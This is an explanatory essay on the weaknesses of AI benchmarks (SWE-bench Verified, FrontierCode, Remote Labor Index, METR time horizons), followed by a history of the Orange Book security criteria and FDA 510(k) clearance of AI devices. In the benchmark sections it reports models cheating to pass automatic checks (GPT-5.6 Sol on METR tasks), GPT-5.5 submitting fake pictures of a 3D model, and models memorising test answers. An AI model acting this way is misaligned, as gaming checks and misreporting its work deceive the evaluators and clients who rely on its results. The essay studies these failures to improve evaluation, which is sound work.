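GLUE tested models on a set of tasks instead of one. Most language programs in 2018 could do only one thing, and GLUE's creators wanted to reward programs that could use what they had learned on one task to do another. They asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed these down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models were already too good at the task.

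Models passed GLUE's estimate of human performance in little more than a year. Its creators responded with SuperGLUE, which had harder tasks, half of them question answering, but kept the leaderboard and average score. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE too.

MMLU was a bigger change. By 2020 a large language model could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test what such models had already learned from general training, so they wrote no training set for MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions range from elementary mathematics to law. They also published the answers. This let anyone run the test without a referee, but the answers could easily end up in a model's training data. Without a shared training set, some models could also get more preparation for the test than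 others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this uneven preparation explained much of the newer models' lead on MMLU.

Later exams have mostly made the questions harder. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten answer choices instead of four, and experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to be difficult for current models. These exams still score a model on whether its answers match the official ones.

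Marking answers as right or wrong works badly when a model declines to answer, because a refusal is neither and may be what the developer intended. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some questions about subjects such as biology. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but still scored 53%, a record at the time. One testing company, Vals AI, passed refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and gave Fable 5 an overall score of about 75%. Counting the refusals as failures lowered this only to about 74%, but on some other tests it removed much of Fable 5's lead.

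### A museum of everything

Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE came to resemble the museum in the children's book that gave their paper its title. In the book, Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Researchers had developed the common task method for well-defined jobs, but came to treat a score on a particular benchmark as a measure of vision or language understanding in general.

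Their first reason is that nobody derived the tasks from a theory of the ability they were meant to test. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. GLUE tested little of how context changes a sentence's meaning, and it tested knowledge of language and knowledge of the world together.

About 45% of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another group found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced a very different dataset, with different pictures even for a word like "spice".

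Another problem with averaging is that it treats a point gained on any task as equally valuable. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone deciding which mushrooms to eat might want 99%.

These weaknesses matter more when people read the scores broadly, as Microsoft did when it called its SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to return to specific, practical tasks, and do not think a bigger collection would solve the problem. They suggest studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a model's errors or writing sets of questions to test for a suspected weakness.

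The evidence about what the tests contain is strong, but it does not show that a fixed test can never measure a broad ability. Pollsters can learn about a country by questioning a thousand people because they know which population they are sampling. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so GLUE could not have been a fair sample of them. A test of something with clearer boundaries, such as the work clients buy on a freelance website, could come closer to a fair sample.

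Hardt's defence of rankings still applies, since an arbitrary collection of tasks may put models in the right order. But Microsoft made a claim about how far AI had come, which a ranking cannot support.

### Wider batteries and common scales

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by testing models on more tasks and measuring more qualities. The best-known attempt is Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which a team at Stanford University published in 2022. The team tested 30 models under the same conditions on 16 main scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. Where possible, they measured seven qualities in each scenario, including accuracy, fairness, toxicity and how well a model's confidence matched its results.

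HELM fixes some of the problems Raji and colleagues criticized. Readers can see when an accurate model is also toxic, and the team listed important uses and languages that it had not covered. But most of the scenarios were existing datasets, with whatever flaws they already had. The leaderboard also ranked models by "mean win rate", the share of other models that each one beat, averaged over the scenarios, so a model's win rate can rise when someone adds a weak competitor.

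Others try to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, using a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability on one scale. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a more detailed approach, using 18 scales to rate how much each question demands of abilities such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. They then worked out the level of demand at which a model starts to fail. The resulting profile can help predict whether the model will succeed on a new question.

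These methods improve on a simple average because they account for difficulty. But they can only use questions already in a benchmark. If few benchmarks involve working with an awkward client, a model's place on the scale is weak evidence of how well it would do so.

Epoch AI's own tests suggest that a model can rank first on the Capabilities Index without being able to do an employee's job, although the index may well rank the models correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards expected of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the top two on the index, and found that none met the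 standard for an employee.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Programming looks ideal for practical tests because a program can check whether code works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a real bug report or feature request, along with the project's code, and writes a change. To succeed, the change must pass the tests that came with the human programmer's solution and older tests that check that everything else still works.

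Before anyone used these tests to grade AI, programmers wrote them to check one particular solution, so a different but equally good one could fail. Some problem descriptions were also too vague, and some tests failed unpredictably depending on how the computer was set up. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

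By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown, so it audited the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

The 59.4% with serious faults came to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required details the description did not mention. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked for fixes to three.

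A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that, and some of their success came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the researchers considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a setting called "edit_only". The tests needed this setting, but the problem description did not clearly require it.

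To find out how widespread such memorisation was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three showed signs of it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of one problem's description and solution from the problem's identification number alone.

In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described SWE-bench as a benchmark that "the labs love to list" when they release models. Only days later, OpenAI gave up the benchmark and urged other developers to follow. SWE-bench Verified has since become much less prominent. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the new models on SWE-bench Pro and a newer test, FrontierCode. In November, Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* compared coding ability using FrontierCode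 2.0 and another new test, FrontierSWE v2. News reports do not cover every score a company publishes, so some developers may still list the old test lower in their announcements. Epoch AI also still lists results on 484 of the 500 problems, despite its "Flawed" label.

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test for about 18 months, too short a time to count as lock-in, but SWE-bench Pro kept its format. A model gets a description of a problem in a real project, and its score is the share of problems for which its code passes the tests.

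### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which code changes to accept, or "merge". They may reject a change that works but is hard to read or alters unrelated files. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models with high scores on the older benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers would not have accepted.

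Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent, launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure this. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for meeting a weighted list of requirements, which also covers lesser matters such as style.

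In one task, a model has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning, but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had listed this flaw as a reason to reject the change.

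The test applies a new criterion in a familiar format. The tasks are fixed, and maintainers do not review each new answer. Programs check what they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written instructions. The designers also try to cheat on each task before they accept it.

Cognition has brought back one part of the common task method by keeping FrontierCode's tasks private. This makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks for faults as easily as OpenAI's engineers could with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's page on a later version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

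Results are also still reported as a headline number. On FrontierCode 2.0, Franzen reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Such a number does not show how much effort the model used. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. At the maximum setting, it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting just below.

FrontierSWE v2 has much longer tasks, such as rewriting the program git in another programming language, and gives a model up to 20 hours for each. Yet according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the main result is again a mean, taken over five attempts at each of 34 tasks. The site also publishes each model's best and worst attempts, which help show whether the model is reliable.

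### Paid work judged by people

The Remote Labor Index is further from the old format because people judge the results. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

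An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The main metric is the "automation rate", the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

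Part of the rise came from changes in how the agents worked. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the newer agents had a second AI that acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while the others were limited to $50. These are reasonable conditions for finding out what AI can do, but they make it harder to credit the whole gain to the model.

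The same article describes an attempt to save money by using AI judges. The judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order, but the automation rates they gave were nearly three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model. A cheap judge might be good enough for ranking agents, but its scores would be seriously misleading for estimating how much paid work AI can do, which is the purpose of the index.

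The Remote Labor Index still uses fixed projects and one main score. But it answers part of the objection from Raji and colleagues, because its projects come from an actual market rather than from researchers' interests. Its results apply to self-contained freelance projects and may not apply to a job that depends on knowing an employer's business.

### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems acting on their own, changed the unit of measurement. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the result is a length of time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is:

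chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is 30 minutes in this example.

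The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person. The model also does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

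A scale based on how long tasks take humans can stay in use when the tasks change, whereas percentage scores on an exam are no longer comparable once the questions are replaced. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it kept the same unit and method, so it could continue its existing record.

METR's scoring is more traditional. It uses well-specified tasks that a program can mark, and it warns that most real jobs are messier. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic checks. The link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI may also be weaker outside software. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

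METR has also run short of difficult tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks, the details of the calculation matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

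Cheating caused an even larger problem in June. According to Metavert, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. An automatic check is only a proxy for the work somebody wants done, and a more capable model may find more ways to pass the check without doing the work.

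### Tests for dangerous abilities

A company that tests for dangerous abilities wants to know whether a model has reached a certain threshold. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, classifies a model as high-risk if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. That depends on what the novice could do without the model, so a percentage of correct answers cannot show whether a model meets this threshold.

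Companies still rely partly on tests in the old format. Multiple-choice questions are an easy way to test knowledge of biology. In a typical cybersecurity exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which a program can check. OpenAI also tracks progress in autonomous programming under its framework, so the faults in SWE-bench Verified affected its risk assessments as well as its marketing. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, and when the ability being tested is itself a risk, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it.

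"Uplift" trials are a clearer break from earlier tests. Researchers let one group of people use the model, give another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare how well the two groups do on a task related to the danger. This is much closer to OpenAI's criterion, but it takes far longer than a set of questions, and researchers have to use harmless tasks in place of the real one.

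Franzen notes that companies used different tasks for a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, which makes their scores hard to compare. That is a nuisance for a customer, but rankings matter less to a company deciding whether to release its own model, because the company mainly needs to know which attacks the model can carry out. The doubts that Lotfi and colleagues raise about safety scores apply more strongly to tests of whether a model would misuse such an ability than to tests of whether it has the ability.

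Success on a fixed test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the task may be faulty or the model may have needed better tools. In each evaluation, METR's staff therefore try different software on a small, separate set of tasks and fix avoidable failures before they run the main test.

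## Computer security criteria written for military mainframes

Public benchmarks can lose their users within months, but official criteria are harder to abandon because governments and their suppliers build procedures around them. A well-documented example is the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense published in 1983 and which people called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The Orange Book was written mainly for a single large computer that many people shared. It stayed in force until the late 1990s, by which time offices had moved to smaller, networked computers.

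### Secrets on a shared computer

Early computers ran one job after another, and agencies that handled secrets kept the machines in locked vaults. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. By 1970 the command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on the same mainframes, which people without security clearances would also use.

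Nobody knew how to make shared computers secure. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), an Air Force panel reported in 1972 that "tiger teams" had got past the security controls of every system they had tried to break. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

Researchers responded by expressing the rules for secret documents mathematically. In the best-known model, by D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, a program running for someone with Secret clearance cannot read a Top Secret file, and a program that is reading Top Secret data cannot write to an unclassified file. Without the second rule, software with hidden instructions could copy Top Secret data into a file that anyone could read.

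Information could still leak indirectly. Suppose a computer stops anyone from changing a file while somebody else is reading it. A program with Top Secret access could open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An uncleared program could then receive the message by repeatedly trying to change the file. Engineers called this a covert channel, and they found they could slow such channels but not get rid of them all.

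At first the military paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a defence official, pushed for the government to publish security criteria instead, and for computer companies to build commercial products that met them. The Department of Defense opened an evaluation centre at the National Security Agency in 1981, and the centre published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983.

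### Seven classes

Evaluators put each product in one of seven classes. The table's descriptions follow the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), and the counts are sums of Lipner's yearly figures.

| Class | Main requirement added at this class | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed to reach a higher class) | not listed |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
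| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security-related events | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, which the computer enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy, covering the whole system and covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamperproof core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | No new features, but a mathematical check of the design | 4 |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who can see it. From B1 upwards, the computer also enforces the classification label, whatever the owner wants.

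The centre expected companies to start at C2, move quickly to B1, and then begin the important work of building B2 to A1 systems. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". But 61 of the 76 evaluations, counting repeat evaluations of new versions, were at B1 or below. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, followed evaluations under the Orange Book and its successors from 1984 to 2006 and found that few products ever changed level.

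### One scale for two qualities

Each class combined security features with a level of assurance, which is the evidence that the features work. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) compares assurance to the difference between two picnic tables that look the same, only one of which is made of treated wood. Buyers cannot see this kind of difference in a computer product either, so evaluators look at how the maker designed, documented and tested it.

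The centre considered separating the two, as Marvin Schaefer, who became its chief scientist in 1982, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE, a research organisation that advised the government, proposed that developers choose the requirements that suited each product's use. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, opposed this and prevailed. He argued that government purchasing officers knew how to buy things but could not compare technical designs, so they needed a single scale that would let them ask for a B2 system and reject anything lower.

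A single scale was easy to use but could give strange results. An early draft listed KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system, as a candidate for A1. Schaefer writes that it met all the A1 requirements for structure and mathematical checking. But it could not track what individual users did inside the virtual machines it ran, so it failed requirements from the C classes and would have received a D.

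The scale also reflected military priorities. Banks worried more about people altering their records than reading them, but a company that added protection against improper changes got no credit for it. The centre told the National Research Council that it was too early to set criteria for such protection because it had no formal mathematical model yet. The Council pointed out that the Orange Book required no formal model below B2, and most of the rated systems businesses used were below that level.

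### Years of interpretation

Evaluators found problems in drafts of the criteria. But the centre's managers stopped making changes after August 1983, because they wanted every branch of the military to accept the text as an official standard and feared that new wording would reopen old arguments. The text became a standard in December 1985. Schaefer calls it "a painful and bitter pill" to defend criteria that the staff knew were flawed.

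The centre issued interpretations instead. Evaluators had to decide, for example, how far login rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could already touch the equipment. They treated each decision like a legal precedent, and one could take from weeks to years. Schaefer says the interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a tendency people called "criteria creep". Lipner's example is design documentation. The Orange Book required very little of it at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more, and companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

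A draft from the centre had named IBM's RACF, an add-on for mainframes, as a typical C2 product, but in 1984 it became the only product ever to receive the lower C1 rating. Lipner remembers that the discussion centred on whether new files could contain data left over from deleted ones. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says the problem was that customers could switch off the log of security events.

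Systems aiming for the highest classes took longest. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began in 1984, and the system received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Smith reports that the secure core of another system, LOCK, took 211,000 hours of labour, about a century of full-time work for one person. Its developers followed the A1 process but never completed an evaluation.

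Products could be out of date before they were ready to sell. The computer company DEC began planning an A1 system for its VAX machines in 1981. By the time outside users began full tests in late 1989, the system's hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and the system did not support Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers. DEC cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that DEC had a time-sharing system to sell in "a world that had largely moved to work stations".

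Secure systems faced weak demand as well as slow evaluation. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the first A1 system, SCOMP, and its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market for a new version by at most 5% compared with a B3 rating. Government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products were expensive and old-fashioned, so few people bought them, which raised the price of each copy further. US export controls also kept some foreign customers away.

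The government eventually lowered its aims. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, but few of the products could do what the Military Airlift Command had wanted.

### Networks and databases

A computer that passed its evaluation as a stand-alone machine could become unsafe once it was connected to others. In 1991 the National Research Council found that the centre had not evaluated network software as part of any computer it had rated, although many of those computers would be connected to networks. Adding the software formally voided the evaluation, and a mistake in that unexamined code could let an intruder in. Five years later, Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating that applied only to a stand-alone machine with its floppy drive disabled.

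The 1972 Air Force panel whose ideas shaped the Orange Book predicted that computers would become cheap enough for each user to have one, and that organisations would link them to share data. But the Orange Book defined its classes for a stand-alone machine, which was the problem its writers knew best.

The centre tried to extend the criteria to networks and databases. In 1987 it published a separate volume on networks, the Trusted Network Interpretation, and later one on databases. Schaefer and several colleagues opposed both, because engineers knew much less about securing networks and databases than about securing a single operating system. The National Research Council judged that the part of the network volume closest to the Orange Book had little application to real networks, which usually mix products from several makers, and that the volume's rules for combining rated products had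 not proved very useful.

The Bell–LaPadula model behind the B and A classes was also awkward in the new setting. Its rules depend on knowing which parts of a system are reading and which are being read. Blacker's developers found many cases in a network where this was unclear and had to work out the answer from basic principles. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a system based on the model was almost unusable for secure email.

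The old ratings also affected how buyers thought about networks. The National Research Council often heard people say that a whole system of computers from different suppliers needed to be "B1". The label described a single product, so a network of B1 computers could still have weaknesses that none of the individual evaluations had covered. This resembles the reuse of BLEU for dialogue, where people kept a familiar measure although they were measuring something different.

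### Europe separates the scales

The American centre did not evaluate foreign companies' products, which encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint draft, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC. ITSEC gave a product separate ratings for features (F1 to F10) and assurance (E0 to E6), which the Orange Book had combined. A simple device could therefore earn a high assurance rating without having every feature of a military mainframe.

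ITSEC still drew heavily on the Orange Book. Its classes F1 to F5 roughly matched the features of C1 to B3, and its levels E2 to E6 roughly matched the assurance of C2 to A1. The new material was mostly in F6 to F10, which covered subjects such as unauthorised changes, availability and networks. The National Research Council noted that every Orange Book rating had an ITSEC equivalent, so an American company could in principle convert its Orange Book certificate to an ITSEC one if governments agreed to recognise each other's results.

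The Council's recommendations show how existing investment can protect a criterion from change. The Council thought the United States needed new, more flexible criteria, but it opposed any change that would waste what companies had already spent on meeting the Orange Book. It therefore proposed starting from the Orange Book's C2 and B1 classes and adding to them. It was willing to make larger changes to the network volume, partly because companies had not yet invested much in it.

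By Smith's counts, ITSEC evaluations far outnumbered Orange Book ones in the 1990s. American companies increasingly had their products evaluated abroad instead of waiting for American reform. A company selling in both the United States and Europe might have to pay for two evaluations, which gave companies and governments a reason to want a single scheme.

The result was the Common Criteria, an international agreement that replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC in 1999. A group of buyers or experts can write a "protection profile", which lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Assurance has its own scale, from Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 1 to EAL 7. This arrangement is close to what Claybrook had proposed and Schell had rejected.

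The new scheme had some of the same problems as the old one. Lipner says that early evaluations still required extensive design documents and frequent interpretations, and Smith cites a 2006 US government report in which an EAL 4 evaluation took between 9 and 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000. Independent researchers were also finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and that it would test specific features instead.

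### The scheme in 2026

The Common Criteria are still in use as an international standard, and a new edition appeared in May 2026. The contents list of its first part, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), separates features from assurance, as ITSEC did. A companion part sets out the components that make up the assurance levels, so graded assurance has outlasted the Orange Book by more than 25 years.

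Outside evaluation has survived too, but developers now hire private laboratories to do it. The American centre used teams from the government and government-funded research organisations, and charged companies nothing. NIAP, which runs the American scheme, defines the private laboratories as ones that a national body has accredited and NIAP has approved. Countries in the agreement recognise each other's certificates. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, this applies only to EAL 1 and 2, or up to EAL 4 for products that meet a jointly developed profile.

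The European Union has since moved to its own scheme, EUCC, which is based on the same standard. According to *One Year of EUCC*, by the evaluation company atsec, the EU's national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high".

Most certificates are now for products that the Orange Book was not designed for. sec-certs' statistics page *Common Criteria* lists 32.8% of all certificates under chips and smart cards and only 3.9% under operating systems. Mandatory classification labels and mathematical design checks survive mainly in specialised products. Lipner could find only one descendant of the systems rated in the high classes still on sale in 2014, an updated SCOMP.

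Regulators are still trying to make the tests cover what products do. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* describes a February 2025 change to the American rules that requires a protection profile to cover the main purpose for which a company markets the product. Without this rule, a narrow profile could let a product earn a certificate for its minor features. A certificate still covers only part of the risk, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns buyers not to rely on one alone.

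### How well the case fits the lock-in claim

The claim that early criteria lock in later evaluation has four parts: the criteria stay in use, they stay because they came early, they shape how later systems are tested, and the result is worse than an available alternative. The evidence from the Orange Book differs for each part.

Governments withdrew the Orange Book about 16 years after it appeared, and regulators have replaced other established tests too, including the laboratory cycles for testing cars. Some of the Orange Book's structure survived, above all the idea of ranking products by assurance. But Schaefer says the letters and numbers of its classes were modelled on bond ratings, so graded ratings were already familiar elsewhere. People designing a security scheme from scratch in 1999 might well have chosen graded ratings anyway.

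There is better evidence that the Orange Book's early start helped keep it in use. The National Research Council wanted to preserve C2 and B1 and cited companies' investment in them, which is a switching cost. But government orders also kept the criteria in use. The "C2 by '92" policy required agencies to buy rated systems, so continued use does not show that agencies would have stayed with the Orange Book by choice. When companies could choose a scheme in the 1990s, many used ITSEC.

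The Orange Book influenced how people judged later systems. Evaluators applied stand-alone ratings to computers meant for networks, buyers asked for "B1" networks, and ITSEC matched many of its levels to the Orange Book's classes. Such influence can be useful. Lipner credits the Orange Book with encouraging companies to add security features that are now common, though he leaves open whether they would have added them without it.

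It is harder to say whether something better was available. Claybrook proposed a more flexible approach before the Orange Book came out, but nobody tested the two side by side, and the later Common Criteria were flexible but had many of the same delays. Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into work that customers never used. Schaefer considers it better than the "swollen and confusing" Common Criteria and regrets that hardly any commercial system now matches the old B2 or A1 products. Both men have a stake in the argument, since Schaefer helped write the Orange Book's criteria and Lipner cancelled a product built to meet them.

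The decision to freeze a text that its own staff knew was flawed looks most like an avoidable error. But a revision in 1984 would have delayed the standard and might have lost it the military's support, and the staff could not be sure that fixing the faults they knew about was worth the risk.

A comparison with AI has to account for how easily companies can opt out of a standard. The US government could order its own agencies to buy rated computers, but it was too small a customer to change how the industry built its products, and companies could earn most of their money elsewhere. It is even easier to stop reporting an AI benchmark. A law that required a certificate for any sale would make opting out much harder, so the end of the Orange Book is weak evidence that such a law would be easy to replace.

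The technical problem was also better defined. The Orange Book could state that a secure computer must never let secret data reach an uncleared user, and engineers could trace this rule through a design that people had written. A general-purpose AI model has no such single rule, and developers train most of its behaviour into it rather than writing it line by line, so evaluators depend much more on testing what the model does. Models also change faster than mainframes did. Blacker spent five years under evaluation, whereas some AI developers replace their leading model several times a year.

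## Medical AI judged against older devices

The Orange Book's evaluators compared each computer with a written list of requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead compares most new medical devices, including nearly all that use AI, with an older device. The agency's past decisions are therefore formally part of the criterion, which makes medical devices a direct test of the lock-in claim.

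### The 510(k) route

The route is named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker first declares an intended use, such as finding wrist fractures on X-rays, and then names a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate determines the new device's risk class, any special controls (extra requirements for that type of device) and the safety and effectiveness information that the maker has to match.

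Next, the maker has to show "substantial equivalence". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker shows that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

Suppose the older device, called the predicate, found 90 of the 100 fractures in a test set and correctly passed 810 of the 900 X-rays without one. Its sensitivity (the share of fractures it finds) and specificity (the share of fracture-free X-rays it correctly passes) are both 90%. A new program that matches both figures on similar X-rays has a good case for FDA clearance, whether or not patients do better when hospitals use it. If the FDA clears the program, other makers can cite it as their own predicate.

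Congress created this system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA broad power to review devices before sale. Thousands of products were already on the market, and without some concession they could have stayed there while near-copies faced expensive trials. In a letter clearing a diabetes app called UpDoc, the FDA (2025) still refers to devices sold before May 28, 1976, the day the law took effect.

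In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked to review the route, concluded that it was a poor way to establish safety and effectiveness. Nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices, so equivalence to one of them, or to a later device cleared by comparison with them, was weak evidence of either. The committee recommended a new system for moderate-risk devices that would combine review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe. The FDA chose to keep the route.

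Fifteen years later, AI makers rely heavily on 510(k). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list that September, and 1,553 of them (96.2%) had come through 510(k). Another 40 had come through De Novo, a route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and 21 through premarket approval, which is meant for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the total.

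### Predicates without AI

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, and recorded each device's task and any recalls. For more than a third of the devices, the immediate predicate had no AI. In the most extreme chains in radiology and haematology, the last predicate with any AI dated from 2001.

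The share has hardly changed since then. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied 168 AI devices from 2024. The makers of 155 of them named an identifiable main predicate. Some chose the same one, so there were 141 different predicates, of which 50 (35.5%) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

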